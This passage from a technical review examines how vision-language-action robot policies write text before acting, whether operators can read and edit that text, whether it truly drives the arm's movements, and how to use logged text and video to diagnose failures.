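The label is easy to read, and a person could replace it between the first and second steps. The edit reaches the action expert if the vision-language model processes the new label before the expert runs. The expert also uses the hidden states for the images, so here too it can find a target without the label.

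*π0.5* (2025) explains that information flows only from the vision-language model, which writes the label, to the action expert. The expert can use the hidden states behind the label, but the vision-language model has no access to the expert's computation, so the label can't reflect the actions the expert generates. If the expert sends the arm towards the wrong object, the label will still name the right one, at least until new camera images show the mistake, so a supervisor has to watch the arm as well as read the label.

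### A planner that instructs an action model

Other developers use two models and send language from one to the other. Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 1.5, released in September 2025, works alongside a planner called Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, where ER stands for embodied reasoning. The press report *Google DeepMind unveils its first “thinking” robotics AI* describes how they would sort laundry into whites and colours:

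1. The planner receives the request and images of the clothes, looks things up with tools such as Google Search if necessary, and writes the steps in ordinary language.
2. The action model receives these steps and the camera images, and generates its own thoughts about how to carry out each step.
3. The action model generates the robot's movements.

This produces two texts, the planner's steps and the action model's thoughts. An edited step always reaches the action model, because the step is its instruction, but the model still generates its own thoughts and could reason its way to a different movement. Editing those thoughts is a separate intervention, and whether it affects the motor commands depends on how the action model works internally.

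Using two models can also remove one of the shortcuts. If the action model receives "put the white shirt in the left basket" but not the original request to sort the laundry, it has to rely on the planner's text to identify the next garment, because the image shows all the garments but not the overall task. If it also receives the original request, it can again infer the next garment without that text.

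Dividing the work between two models has drawbacks, which Lin and colleagues measured by building a two-model system. They used Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general-purpose model, as the planner and fine-tuned π0 to carry out its commands. On three long cooking and drink-mixing tasks, with 20 trials each, OneTwoVLA succeeded in 87% of trials on average, 24 percentage points more than the two-model system. The planner sometimes gave commands that the robot couldn't carry out, such as adding green onion when there was none. It was also slow. When an oil bottle slipped from the gripper, the planner reported the problem only after the arm had reached the pouring position. These results may not apply to planners trained for robots, such as DeepMind's, but they show that a readable instruction can be impossible to follow or out of date.

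DeepMind has kept this division in its newer models. The planner released in April 2026 can call vision-language-action models as tools, according to SiliconANGLE's *DeepMind launches Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 to meet precise physical AI demands* (2026). The newest family, Gemini Robotics 2, followed at the end of July (The Robot Report, *Google DeepMind says Gemini Robotics 2 enables full body control*, 2026). Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 2* describes three specialist models that work as one system: an action model, an embodied reasoning model that makes detailed plans, and a lighter action model that runs on the robot's own hardware. The reasoning model hands execution to an action model or a human operator, according to the newsletter article *gemini robotics er 2 explained* (2026). Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* (2026) lists text and images among the lighter model's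 inputs, so a person or another program can instruct it directly.

It is less clear what operators can see. Google DeepMind (2025) wrote that Gemini Robotics 1.5 "thinks before taking action and shows its process". The company also advertised robots that make their decisions more transparent in natural language and can explain their approach as they act. But an explanation given on request may not be the text that the model used to choose its movement. Gemini Robotics 2 separates the planner from the action model, which makes a readable link between them possible but doesn't guarantee that operators can see the messages. A buyer would need to ask whether the software displays and records the planner's steps, the action model's thoughts, or only a summary.

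Physical Intelligence has moved towards a separate planner too. The newest model named in the list of posts by Physical Intelligence is π0.7, from April 2026. In October the company began to offer its latest models to customers through a test version of a cloud service. Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026), in *π0.7*, describe the following path:

1. A high-level policy with the same architecture as the action model receives the robot's observations, the task and the previous subtask instructions. It writes the next one, such as "open the fridge door".
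2. A separate image generator takes this instruction and the current camera images and produces subgoal images, similar to those in HALO.
3. π0.7 receives the task, the subtask instruction, the subgoal images, recent camera images and the robot's joint positions. Its action expert generates the movement.

The prompt can also specify the type of motor command and how fast and how well the robot should perform the task. These descriptions are meant to allow training on slow or failed attempts without teaching the robot to imitate them when good work is requested.

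An edit to the subtask instruction can reach the action expert both as text and through the subgoal images, but the images change only if the image generator runs again. If a person changes "open the fridge door" to "open the drawer" but the software keeps the old images, π0.7 receives words about a drawer and a picture of an open fridge. Ai and colleagues introduced the images because they specify details that the words leave out, such as how to grasp the handle, so an outdated image could well override the new words. During training, they also randomly left out parts of the prompt, so π0.7 learned to act without a subtask instruction or without images.

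π0.7 makes it easy for a person to take over the writing. Ai and colleagues state that either the high-level policy or a human can provide the subtask instruction, and people coached the robot in this way through unfamiliar tasks. On the web page for the model, Physical Intelligence has fields for the subtask instruction, the subgoal, and the desired quality and speed. An operator could therefore see the text that π0.7 receives, though it is unclear whether customers of the cloud service get the same view.

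### Passing on hidden states instead of words

Ling, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *Guide, Think, Act*, built a policy in which the action generator receives the hidden states of the reasoning instead of its words. It works in three steps:

1. A vision-language model with about 2 billion parameters receives the image from the main camera and the instruction, along with any mark that a user has made on the image. It writes a text in three parts: the subtasks, the location of the target, and a rough path for the gripper as a series of points in the image.
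2. The software stores the hidden states of these text tokens.
3. A separate action head reads the stored states through attention. It also receives the current images from the main camera and a camera on the wrist, and the robot's measured state. From these inputs it generates action chunks by flow matching.

The action head runs more often than the reasoning model and reuses the latest stored hidden states until new ones arrive. It doesn't receive the instruction directly, so any information about the task that can't be inferred from the images has to come through these states. This makes it harder for the action head to bypass the reasoning, but the hidden states can still carry information that isn't in the text.

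Let $x$ stand for everything the reasoning model received, $c_1, \dots, c_N$ for the tokens of its text, and $h_i$ for the hidden states at token $i$. Let $o$ be the current images and robot state that the action head receives, and $a$ the action chunk. Then

$$h_i = f(x, c_1, \dots, c_i), \qquad a \sim \pi(a \mid o, h_1, \dots, h_N).$$

The second expression does not contain the words $c_i$. If a person changes a word on the screen but the software does not update the stored $h_i$, the robot acts as it would have without the edit. For the edit to affect the robot's actions, the software has to run the reasoning model over the new text and replace the stored states. If the edit begins at token $k$, only the states from $k$ onwards can change. Recomputing the states is quicker than writing the text again, because a transformer can process all the tokens of an existing text at once.

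The order of the three parts also matters. If a person changes the target from one cup to another but keeps the old gripper path, the recomputed states will still include points leading to the first cup. The person also has to correct the path, or let the model write it again after the corrected target.

The recomputed states still depend on $x$ as well as the words, because $x$ is an input to $f$. The states at the token "cup" can include the position of a hammer in the image, or details of the instruction that the text never mentions. They can also reflect the model's confidence. The word "left" looks the same whether the model gave it a probability of 51% or 99%, but the hidden states behind it can differ. One token from a vocabulary of 100,000 can convey at most $\log_2 100{,}000 \approx 17$ bits, whereas its hidden states may consist of thousands of numbers, so they have plenty of room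 for this extra information.

Hidden states therefore give the action head a second source of information beside the text. Ling and colleagues train the head to reproduce recorded movements, which encourages it to use anything in the states that helps to predict those movements, whether or not the words express it. They later train the reasoning model and the action head together, so errors in the actions could change the hidden states while the words stay much the same.

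The same channel exists wherever an action generator draws on hidden states, including in π0.5 and embodied chain-of-thought. In π0.7, Ai and colleagues prevent errors in the action expert's output from changing the vision-language model. But they also train that model to predict actions as tokens, so its hidden states may still carry information about movement. RT-H and the systems with a separate planner discard the hidden states used to write the text and pass only the words to the action generator. It has to build new hidden states from those words and the image, so an edit to the text reaches it without special steps.

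Ling and colleagues left out each of the three parts of the text in turn. On four simulated tasks that reproduce a real robot's set-up, the full policy succeeded 81.2% of the time. Success fell to 78.1% without the gripper path, to 68.8% without the subtasks, and to 66.7% without the target location. The percentages seem to come from 24 trials per task. If so, the drop without the gripper path is three trials out of 96 and could easily be chance. The action head can apparently infer most of the path from the images, so edits to the path may have little effect.

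The larger drops show that writing about subtasks and targets helps the policy, but not whether the benefit comes from the words or the hidden states, since leaving out part of the text removes both. A version that reasoned in free-form text succeeded only 65.6% of the time, so extra tokens to compute with are not enough on their own. Separating the effect of the words from that of the hidden states would require changing the description of the target while keeping the text's format and length, recomputing the states, and seeing which object the arm approaches.

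A policy can also use the hidden states without writing the text. *VLA-Δ* (Lu, Li and colleagues, September 2026) has the action expert read the hidden states of extra, learned input tokens. It trains these states partly by having the vision-language model use them to describe how the scene will change. While writing the description, the model can use only the learned tokens and the preceding text, so all information from the image has to pass through those tokens. When the robot is running, the policy skips the description, so the operator has nothing to read or edit, though the training text may still shape what the robot does.

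The table compares the designs, with π0.7 in a separate row because of its additional inputs.

| Design | Other inputs to the action generator | What a person can read | What a person can edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| One stream of text and action tokens (embodied chain-of-thought, RT-H-Joint) | Image, instruction | The whole text, if the software shows it before the action | The text, if the policy continues from the edited version |
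| Two questions to one model (RT-H) | Image, task | The language motion, up to one step ahead | The phrase in the second question |
| Switching between writing and acting (OneTwoVLA) | Current images, images from the last time it wrote, instruction, robot state | The latest text, which may be half a minute old | The stored text, or the instruction through spoken or typed remarks |
| Subtask label and action expert (π0.5) | Hidden states for the images and the rest of the prompt | A short subtask label | The label, if the model processes it again before acting |
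| Planner and action model (Gemini Robotics 1.5 and 2) | Images; in version 1.5, also the action model's own thoughts | The planner's steps and any thoughts, if the operator's software displays them | The step sent to the action model, if the operator has access to it |
| High-level policy and action model (π0.7) | Task, subgoal images, recent camera images, joint positions, desired speed and quality, type of motor command | The subtask instruction and the subgoal images | The subtask instruction, with new subgoal images to match |
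| Action head that reads hidden states (*Guide, Think, Act*) | Images from two cameras, robot state; no direct copy of the instruction | The subtasks, the target location and the gripper path | The text, only if the software recomputes the hidden states |

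## Deciding whether to generate the text at run time

A robot that writes before it acts moves more slowly, because its actions have to wait for the text. OpenVLA, an open-source policy with 7 billion parameters, generates 7 tokens per action. Zawalski and colleagues trained the same kind of model to write embodied chain-of-thought first, so it generates about 350. *Training Strategies for Efficient Embodied Reasoning* (Chen, Belkhale and colleagues, 2025) reports that such a policy produces 0.3 to 0.5 actions a second on an RTX 4090 graphics card, compared with 3 to 4 for a policy that writes nothing. Optimised software on a faster data-centre chip raised the writing policy's rate to only about 1 or 1.2 actions a second.

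A developer can avoid the delay of generating the text by skipping it, but then an operator has nothing to read or edit. The choice depends on how much the text improves the robot's actions, and on whether the policy has to write it at run time to get that improvement or only has to have learned from it.

### Success rates with and without text

Zawalski and colleagues compared several policies on a real robot arm, with 314 trials each, split between a familiar and an unfamiliar camera position.

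| Policy | Text before the action | Familiar view | Unfamiliar view |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | None | 44% | 30% |
| RT-2-X (55 billion parameters, more training data) | None | 47% | 48% |
| Plan-only version | Plans and subtasks | 48% | 48% |
| Embodied chain-of-thought | Full chain | 66% | 64% |

OpenVLA and the embodied chain-of-thought policy started from the same vision-language model and learned from the same demonstrations, so the text seems to account for the gaps of 22 and 34 points. Those gaps are far larger than the standard errors of about 4 points. Writing only plans and subtasks helped much less. In the familiar view it added 4 points, which could be due to chance.

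The full chain helped most when the instruction needed interpreting or the target was unfamiliar. In the familiar view, success rose from 25% to 88% at putting "the edible object" in a bowl, and from 10% to 100% at moving a mushroom to a measuring tape or a detergent bottle. Routine tasks gained less, and success at putting a mushroom in a tall cup fell from 80% to 30%. Each figure comes from only a few trials.

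RT-H, which writes a short motion phrase, also did better than RT-2, the policy it was built on. Belkhale and colleagues ran 80 trials per method on eight difficult tasks. RT-2 succeeded in about 20 trials (25%) and RT-H in about 32 (40%). RT-2 failed every trial on four of the tasks, and RT-H did so on two. A version that used arbitrary numbers in place of phrases did much worse, which suggests that part of RT-H's gain came from the wording.

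Both experiments compare a policy that learned from text and also wrote text at run time with a policy that did neither, so they can't show whether the learning or the writing made the difference.

### Learning from the text without writing it

Chen and colleagues considered three reasons why text might help a robot policy. Learning to write it could give the network better internal representations of the scene. Having it present during training could make the step from image to action easier to learn. Or the extra tokens could simply give the network more computation before it acts. They trained a policy to test each idea and ran it on LIBERO-90, first with the standard scenes, then with objects in new positions, and then with distracting objects as well. Each policy ran 13,500 simulated episodes. They then tried the most promising versions on a real arm, with 111 trials each.

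| Version | What it learns from | Output before the action at run time | LIBERO-90, average | Real arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Actions only | Nothing | 67.4% | 50.5% |
| Full chain | Text followed by the action | Text | 76.6% | 77.5% |
| Pre-training | Text alone, then actions alone | Nothing | 72.8% | 69.4% |
| Co-training | Text and actions in separate examples, mixed together | Nothing | 69.3% | not tested |
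| Dropout | Text followed by the action, with the text missing from some examples | Nothing, though it can write | 76.4% | 60.4% |
| Scaffolding | As for dropout, but with no training in writing the text | Nothing | 70.3% | not tested |
| Thinking tokens | Actions preceded by meaningless tokens | 100 to 300 meaningless tokens | 63.4–63.9% | not tested |

The meaningless tokens made the policy worse, so extra computation does not explain the benefit, at least for this model of about a billion parameters. Dropout did 6 points better than scaffolding. Both let the policy use the text to predict the action during training, but only the dropout version also learned to write the text. A policy therefore seems to gain from learning to write the text even if it never writes any at run time.

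Co-training on the same material helped less than pre-training. Chen and colleagues suspect that a network that learns to write and act at the same time uses largely separate parameters for each, while one that learns to write first has to build its actions on parameters that already represent objects, positions and steps.

In simulation, the dropout policy did as well without text as the full-chain policy did with it. On the real arm, dropout fell 17 points short of the full chain, and pre-training fell 8 points short, a gap that could be due to chance. Pre-training kept about 70% of the full chain's gain over the standard policy, and dropout kept about 37%. Chen and colleagues attribute the difference between simulation and the real arm to the variety of the data. LIBERO-90 has 90 tasks whose plans and object lists hardly vary, so the network can memorise what the text would contain. Bridge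 V2, the source of the real arm's training data, contains thousands of tasks.

Without text, the real arm failed mainly by grasping the wrong object or colliding with something. When the target stood on a raised surface, the full-chain policy succeeded in 58% of trials, compared with 33% after pre-training and 25% after dropout. When the instruction was to reach for ketchup, a wrench or a mallet, the success rates were 67%, 0% and 22%, in the same order. Writing text did not help when the task was to move an object to the left or right of another. The full-chain policy succeeded in 75% of those trials, while both versions that wrote nothing succeeded in all of them. Many instructions in Bridge V2 contain "left" and "right", so the policies had plenty of practice with them.

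These results suggest writing the text when the objects or the layout are unfamiliar and skipping it for well-practised work. An operator would also most want to read the text in those unfamiliar situations. Chen and colleagues recommend the full chain for the highest success rate, pre-training for varied tasks that need speed, and dropout for narrow sets of tasks or for users who want to be able to switch the text on.

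If the dropout policy acts without text while a second copy writes text for the operator's screen, that text may still predict what the arm will do, but it doesn't influence the arm, so editing it has no effect. To inspect and correct the actual basis of an action, the operator has to turn on text for the policy that is moving the robot and accept the delay.

### DeepThinkVLA and its two conditions

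Yin, Lin and colleagues (2025) raise a stronger doubt in *DeepThinkVLA*. They argue that text helps a robot policy only if two conditions hold, and is otherwise useless or harmful. One condition concerns how the policy generates its actions, and the other how it learns to connect them with the text.

The first condition, which they call decoding alignment, is that text and actions need different methods of generation. Each word depends on the words before it, so a policy has to write text one token at a time. The parts of a movement, such as the shift and the rotation of the gripper, go together, and a network can work them out at once. DeepThinkVLA therefore does the following:

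1. It receives the images and the instruction and writes a short text, one token at a time.
2. The software adds 70 empty positions after the text, for ten consecutive actions with seven values each.
3. The network fills all 70 positions in a single pass. Every position can draw on the images, the instruction, the whole text and the other positions.

The researchers started from π0-FAST, a version of π0 that generates actions as a sequence of tokens. It succeeded in 85.5% of trials on four LIBERO suites. When they trained it to write text and then actions in a single stream, success fell to 81.3% and each step took four times as long. DeepThinkVLA, before the further training described below, reached 96.8% and took 1.4 times as long as π0-FAST.

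Yin and colleagues attribute the whole 15.5-point difference between the two policies that write text to the decoder. But almost all of the single-stream policy's drop in success came from the suite that tests different goals, where success fell from 88.6% to 74.6%. Success on the other three suites changed by less than 3 points. The policies of Zawalski and colleagues and of Chen and colleagues also write text and actions in one stream, and text improved both of them. So decoding alignment can't be necessary in general for text to help, though it may matter more for policies like π0-FAST that generate long sequences of action tokens. The gain in speed is less open to dispute.

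The second condition is causal alignment, meaning that training has to connect the text to success at the task. A policy that only imitates labelled demonstrations may learn to write in the annotator's style without using what it writes. Yin and colleagues therefore add a stage of reinforcement learning, in which the policy attempts each task several times in simulation. An attempt earns a reward for success and a small reward for text in the right format. The software then compares each attempt with the others in its group of $G$:

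$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \operatorname{mean}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}{\operatorname{std}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}$$

Here $R_i$ is the reward for attempt $i$. A positive $\hat{A}_i$ makes all the text and actions the policy produced in that attempt more likely, and a negative one makes them less likely. If six attempts out of eight succeed, and the format is correct in all eight, $\hat{A}_i$ is about 0.58 for each success and about −1.73 for each failure. A penalty keeps the policy close to what it learned by imitation.

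The reward does not depend on whether the text is true. If an attempt succeeds despite a false sentence, training makes that sentence more likely. This kind of reinforcement learning can strengthen the link between text and success, but it does not assure an operator that the text describes the scene correctly.

Yin and colleagues tested the second condition with Joint-Limit, which changes the simulated robot's dynamics so that carrying out the same plan requires different movements. They also ran DeepThinkVLA with its text masked, replacing the words with placeholders.

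| Policy | Text | Normal dynamics | Changed dynamics | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0-FAST | None | 85.5% | 53.9% | 31.6 |
| DeepThinkVLA, imitation only | Written | 96.8% | 64.8% | 32.0 |
| DeepThinkVLA, imitation only | Masked | 96.4% | 60.5% | 35.9 |
| DeepThinkVLA, with reinforcement learning | Written | 97.0% | 72.6% | 24.4 |
| DeepThinkVLA, with reinforcement learning | Masked | 96.5% | 68.8% | 27.7 |

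Yin and colleagues focus on the first two rows. The policy that had learned its text by imitation lost as much as the policy that wrote none, so they conclude that such text plays no part in adapting to the change. After reinforcement learning, the drop was smaller, and masking the text made it larger again. They take this as evidence that the text had begun to affect the actions.

The masked rows don't support this reading very well. Under the changed dynamics, writing the text added 4.3 points before reinforcement learning and 3.8 points after it. Reinforcement learning added about 8 points with or without the text. The simplest interpretation is that it made the policy better at acting and left the text's modest contribution about the same. The equal drops in the first two rows are also weak evidence that imitated text is useless, because DeepThinkVLA was about 11 points ahead of π0-FAST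 both before and after the change. Part of that lead must come from the decoder, so the comparison can't show whether the text helped.

Under normal dynamics, the results agree with those of Chen and colleagues. Yin and colleagues trained a version of DeepThinkVLA without any text, using the same decoder and reinforcement learning, and it reached 93.8%. The version with text reached 97.0%, or 96.5% with the text masked, so it kept 2.7 points of its 3.2-point advantage without text at run time. Masking also made the policy about eight times faster.

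When the researchers replaced the words with random content, however, average success fell to 85.1%, and success on the suite with different goals fell to 60.2%. They suggest that the policy uses text when it is coherent and falls back on the image when there is none. Random text apparently interferes with both. This fits Trinh and colleagues' finding that renaming an object in DeepThinkVLA's text could redirect the arm. If the policy would work as well without the text, a developer who turns it on for the operator's benefit therefore also lets the policy's writing errors affect the arm, though ordinary errors are probably much less harmful than random text.

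The operator gets fairly little information in return. DeepThinkVLA's text mainly describes the objects and the next subgoal. In a check of 1,000 texts from the trained policy, 38% contained a phrase linking the goal or the state of the scene to the next step. A vision-language model wrote the key labels from images taken when the gripper opened or closed, and the researchers told it to use at most 50 words and not to state success or failure explicitly. This labeling method may help explain why DeepThinkVLA's text falsely said it was holding the cream cheese.

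The evidence for causal alignment also comes only from simulation. Yin and colleagues did not use reinforcement learning on their physical robot, because the failed attempts it requires would have been unsafe. That robot was trained by imitation alone and succeeded in 45% of 60 trials on three tasks.

### Keeping old text to save time

A policy doesn't have to regenerate all of its text before each action. Processing text is much faster than generating it, so the software can save time by keeping some of the old text in the input.

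Zawalski and colleagues tested two ways to avoid rewriting all the text before every action. In the first, the policy rewrites the high-level text, such as the plan and the subtask, only every five steps, but writes the more detailed fields at every step. This made the policy 24% faster. In the second, two copies of the policy run at once. One keeps updating the high-level text, while the other takes the latest version, adds the detailed fields and acts. This made the policy 40% faster but required twice the computing power. Success was 63% with a full rewrite at every step, 72% with the five-step method and 65% with two copies. Each method had 25 trials, so the largest difference is about two trials.

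The main success rates of embodied chain-of-thought, the 66% and 64% given above, come from the five-step version, so they describe a policy whose plan and subtask were often a few steps old.

*Fast ECoT* (Duan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that in 1,110 labelled episodes from Bridge V2, only 8.4% of the plan changed from one step to the next on average. The lists of objects varied much more, partly because the same object got different names at different times.

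Their method, Fast ECoT, uses this repetition to write all the fields at the same time. Normally the policy has to finish the plan before it starts on the subtask. Fast ECoT gives each field the current image and the previous step's version of the fields that come before it:

$$r_i^t \sim P(r_i \mid o^t, g, r_1^{t-1}, \dots, r_{i-1}^{t-1})$$

The term $r_i^t$ is field $i$ at step $t$, $o^t$ is the current observation and $g$ is the instruction. The action counts as the last item in the series, so it depends on all the fields from the previous step. The fields and the action within a step can be generated in parallel because none depends on another. The fields differ greatly in length, and when a short one is done, the software immediately starts new work on the free processor capacity. The method needs no retraining.

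In an asynchronous version, the robot acts as soon as the action is ready and finishes generating the text in the background. Duan and colleagues tested these methods on the four LIBERO suites, with 100 trials per suite.

| Method | Average success | Time per step |
|---|---|---|
| Full rewrite at every step | 70.3% | 5.0 s |
| High-level text held for five steps | 66.5% | 3.5 s |
| High-level text updated asynchronously | 71.0% | 3.7 s |
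| Full rewrite with lower numerical precision | 75.3% | 2.2 s |
| Fast ECoT | 80.0% | 2.2 s |
| Fast ECoT, asynchronous | 77.5% | 0.7 s |

Here the five-step method did slightly worse than a full rewrite, whereas Zawalski and colleagues found it did slightly better. Either difference could be due to chance. Fast ECoT's improvement over the full rewrite is too large to dismiss as chance. Duan and colleagues suggest that reusing earlier text smooths out inconsistencies between steps. But lowering the network's numerical precision, which doesn't involve reusing text, also raised success by 5 points, so the original policy may just have been easy to improve on.

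On a physical arm, the asynchronous version cut the time per step from 5.6 to 0.7 seconds and succeeded in 70% of trials, the best result among the methods compared. The physical test matters because a simulator normally pauses while the policy computes, whereas a real cup can roll away during a five-second delay.

### How held text goes out of date

Suppose a policy rewrites its subtask every five steps. At step 1 it writes "move to the mushroom", and at step 2 the gripper closes on the mushroom. The screen keeps showing "move to the mushroom" until step 6, and the policy still receives this outdated subtask as input when it chooses its moves in steps 3 to 5. It may ignore the subtask, because the image shows the mushroom in the gripper, or it may hesitate over an object it already holds. If it ignores the subtask, the text will mislead an operator who reads it, even though the robot is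 doing the right thing.

Belkhale and colleagues rejected a fixed update schedule for RT-H because motions such as "close gripper" often have to begin at a precise moment, which may fall between two updates. A motion phrase may be wrong after one action, whereas a plan for the whole task can stay valid for a minute.

Object locations also go out of date quickly. A box around a mushroom is wrong once the robot has carried the mushroom away. Zawalski and colleagues tested a variant that writes the object boxes right after the plan, so the software can reuse both instead of regenerating them. This made the policy 30–50% faster, but success fell from 69% to 60% over 106 trials. Outdated boxes may have caused the drop, but so could chance or the variant's other change, predicting future gripper positions.

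In Fast ECoT, different parts of the text can be out of date by different amounts. If the policy changes its subtask from "pick up the mushroom" to "move to the cup" at step 10, it writes the motion phrase at the same moment, but from the old subtask. The action at step 11 then receives the new subtask with a motion phrase based on the old one. The action at step 12 is the first that is sure to receive a motion phrase based on the new subtask. At 2.2 seconds per step, that is more than four seconds after the change. Every field also draws on the current image, so the motion phrase may change sooner.

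The current action also always uses the previous step's text, not the newest text on the screen. In the asynchronous version, the text can be even older. Duan and colleagues found that this version's success on the suite that varies the objects fell from 83% to 75%, and they suspect that the locations in the text didn't match the actual scene. With 100 trials for each figure, this drop too could be chance.

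An operator's display should therefore show when the policy wrote each field, and the log should record which version the action generator received. Otherwise, someone reviewing a failure could easily compare an action with text that the policy wrote too late to influence it.

### Replacing the words

The remaining options remove the text from the control loop. The simplest is to train on text and skip it when the robot runs, as Chen and colleagues do with pre-training and dropout. The ZR-0 policy also skips its text at deployment. Such a policy runs at full speed and keeps some of the benefit of the text, but the operator has only the instruction, the camera images and the arm's movement to interpret.

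Other developers keep an intermediate step but change its form. *Continuous Reasoning for Vision-Language-Action* (Wu, Matsushima and Ota, 2026) argues that language is too coarse for controlling movement. A step such as "pick up the cup" stays the same while the robot executes many action chunks, so it offers little guidance about the chunk needed now. This criticism is fair for plans and subtask labels, but it applies less to RT-H's motion phrases, which can change with every action.

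Their policy computes a small set of vectors, which they call continuous thoughts, and never turns them into text. It works as follows:

1. The model computes the vectors one after another from the images and the instruction.
2. An encoder compresses them into codes, and training keeps the distribution of these codes close to a standard normal distribution. A decoder turns the codes back into vectors.
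3. The action generator uses the decoded vectors, along with the images and the instruction, to produce a series of action chunks by flow matching.

During training, a second copy of the model, whose weights are a running average of the first copy's, must predict the correct actions from the same codes. This step, called self-verification, is meant to prevent the codes from taking a form that only one version of the network can use.

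The word "verification" could mislead a supervisor, because the second copy checks only whether the codes help predict actions. No person can check whether the codes describe the scene correctly. The second copy also receives the images and the instruction, so it could predict the actions well while relying little on the codes. Other policies can bypass their text in the same way.

The policy's average success on LIBERO-PRO was 64.0%, against 58.0% for π0.5. LIBERO-PRO is a version of the LIBERO tasks that changes the appearance or position of objects, the wording of the instruction, or the task itself. Most of the improvement came from moved objects, where success rose from 26.8% to 39.3%, and changed tasks, where it rose from 24.8% to 37.1%. Wu, Matsushima and Ota consider these the most revealing tests, because a policy can often cope with a new colour or a reworded instruction by repeating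 a memorised movement. On two real robots, average success on subtasks was 40.4% and 26.3% higher than π0.5's. Their main comparison doesn't include the same model writing text, so it doesn't establish whether the vectors work better than words would have.

ACoT-VLA reasons in the form of actions. This brings the intermediate step closer to the motor commands, and an operator could perhaps view it as a path drawn over the camera image. The path can show that the arm is about to hit a pot, but if the policy has mistaken a hammer for a screwdriver, the operator can't see this until the path leads to the hammer, and even then the path doesn't explain why.

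Fast-ThinkAct uses latent plans, which are hidden states that can be turned into words for people to read. The robot doesn't have to wait for the words, and software could produce them only when an operator asks or when it stores a log. But the words are a translation of the plan, and may leave out details that influence the movement or add plausible ones that don't. Editing the translation also has no effect on the robot unless the developer has built a way to turn the corrected words back into hidden states.

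## Reading the text to predict actions and diagnose failures

An operator who reads a policy's text before each action can compare it with what the robot does. Over many subtasks, these comparisons show how well the text predicts the robot's behaviour and which part of the policy needs repair, but they can't show that the text causes the behaviour. For driving models, *VLADriveBench* (2026) reports that measures of agreement between text and actions gave different results from experiments that changed the text.

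### Filling in a two-by-two table

The operator needs a log of the text, with the time at which the policy wrote each part, and a video of the same period. The procedure has four steps:

1. Divide the recording into subtasks.
2. Pause the video before the robot starts each subtask, and judge whether the text is right for the scene. It is right if it names a sensible next step and describes the objects correctly.
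3. Play the rest of the subtask, and judge whether the robot did what the text described.
4. Note separately whether the subtask succeeded.

Readers judge the text before watching the robot, because someone who has just seen it succeed may be too generous to its text. Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026) took the same precaution with a driving model in *Drive the Thoughts*. Their annotators judged each text from the camera images and the car's position, without using its planned path. The two annotators first labelled 20 examples to refine their criteria, then agreed on 9 of the 10 further examples they both labelled.

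Annotators also need a rule for text that contradicts itself. When Zawalski and colleagues' robot reached for a hammer, its text labelled the hammer's coordinates "screwdriver", so the action matched the coordinates but not the word. The coordinates are more useful for finding the fault, because they show that the policy confused two objects and that the arm didn't miss its target.

Suppose an operator judges 100 subtasks and arrives at these invented counts:

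| | Robot did what the text described | Robot did something else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text right for the scene | 70 | 15 | 85 |
| Text wrong for the scene | 9 | 6 | 15 |
| Total | 79 | 21 | 100 |

The text was right in 85% of subtasks, and the robot's behaviour matched the text in 79%. The robot succeeded in the 70 subtasks where it followed correct text. If it also did the right thing in 4 of the 6 subtasks where it departed from wrong text, it succeeded in 74% of subtasks overall. The 79% includes 9 subtasks where the robot followed wrong text and excludes the 4 where it succeeded despite wrong text.

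A policy can have higher agreement and still succeed less often. If the four counts were 60, 5, 33 and 2, agreement would be 93%, but the robot would succeed in at most 62% of subtasks. The success rate for whole tasks is lower still. If a task has four subtasks and each succeeds 74% of the time, independently of the others, the robot completes $0.74^4 \approx 30\%$ of its tasks.

Based on the original table, an operator who stopped the robot whenever the text was wrong would have prevented 11 of the 26 failures and interrupted 4 subtasks that would have succeeded. The other 15 failures came with correct text, so reading it would not have helped.

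The repair depends on the cell:

- In the 15 subtasks with correct text that the robot didn't follow, the fault lies in the action generator or its connection to the text, and rewriting the text won't help. The video shows whether the gripper missed the right object or reached for a different one. Misses call for more demonstrations of that movement. A wrong target calls for training or run-time checks that tie the action to the text.
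- In the 9 subtasks where the robot followed wrong text, developers should start with whatever makes the text wrong, such as poor labels or too few training images of the objects that the policy confuses. An operator may also be able to correct the text during the run, provided the text affects the action.
- In the 6 subtasks where the robot departed from wrong text, the operator should check the times in the log, because the policy may have written the text before the scene changed. If the text was current and the robot succeeded anyway, operators should learn not to stop the robot over this kind of text. If the robot failed, there may be two faults to repair.

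The remaining 70 subtasks need no repair, though a policy that ignored its text could have produced all of them.

Errors also carry over from one subtask to the next. If the gripper misses a can and the policy then writes that it should carry the can to the basket, that text is wrong partly because of the miss, so it helps to mark the first fault in each episode. With only 100 subtasks, a count of 15 has a standard error of about 3.6, so another sample could easily give 10 or 20.

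### Where the failures of robot arms lie

Without any text, someone who saw the arm reach for the hammer might suspect a misunderstood instruction, a bad plan, a confusion of objects or poor aim. The mislabelled box suggests a confusion of objects, though the mistake may have begun before the policy wrote that box. Zawalski and colleagues' policy writes its MOVE phrase before its list of objects. If that phrase already directed the arm towards the hammer, the wrong box can't have caused the phrase, although it could still have affected the motor command.

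Zawalski and colleagues write that text and actions "often correlate strongly", but they report no measurement of this. They base the statement on their impression of the trials and a few printed examples.

Sensible text is weak evidence that a policy can control a robot. Zawalski and colleagues showed one version of their model images of robots for which it had never seen text labels. It recognised the grippers and objects and wrote reasonable plans. But when they ran it on simulated tasks for one of these robots, the text contained more mistakes than it did for real images, and the policy did no better than OpenVLA, which writes no text.

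Wu and colleagues come closer to a measurement. They trained and tested a policy on the same ten long LIBERO tasks. They report that its plan text was right 100% of the time and that the robot succeeded in 92% of 500 trials. Most failures came from the action generator, which could produce imprecise movements or movements toward a different subgoal from the one in the text. In the two-by-two table, these trials would almost all fall in the top row.

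The perfect score is less impressive than it sounds because the text covered only the plan and the progress through it, not object positions. The plan follows almost directly from an instruction such as "put both moka pots on the stove", and the policy had seen every task in training. Yet the robot succeeded in only 66% of the trials with the moka pots, compared with 98% or more on half of the tasks. The plan text was equally accurate on every task, so an operator could not have used it to tell which task was likely to fail.

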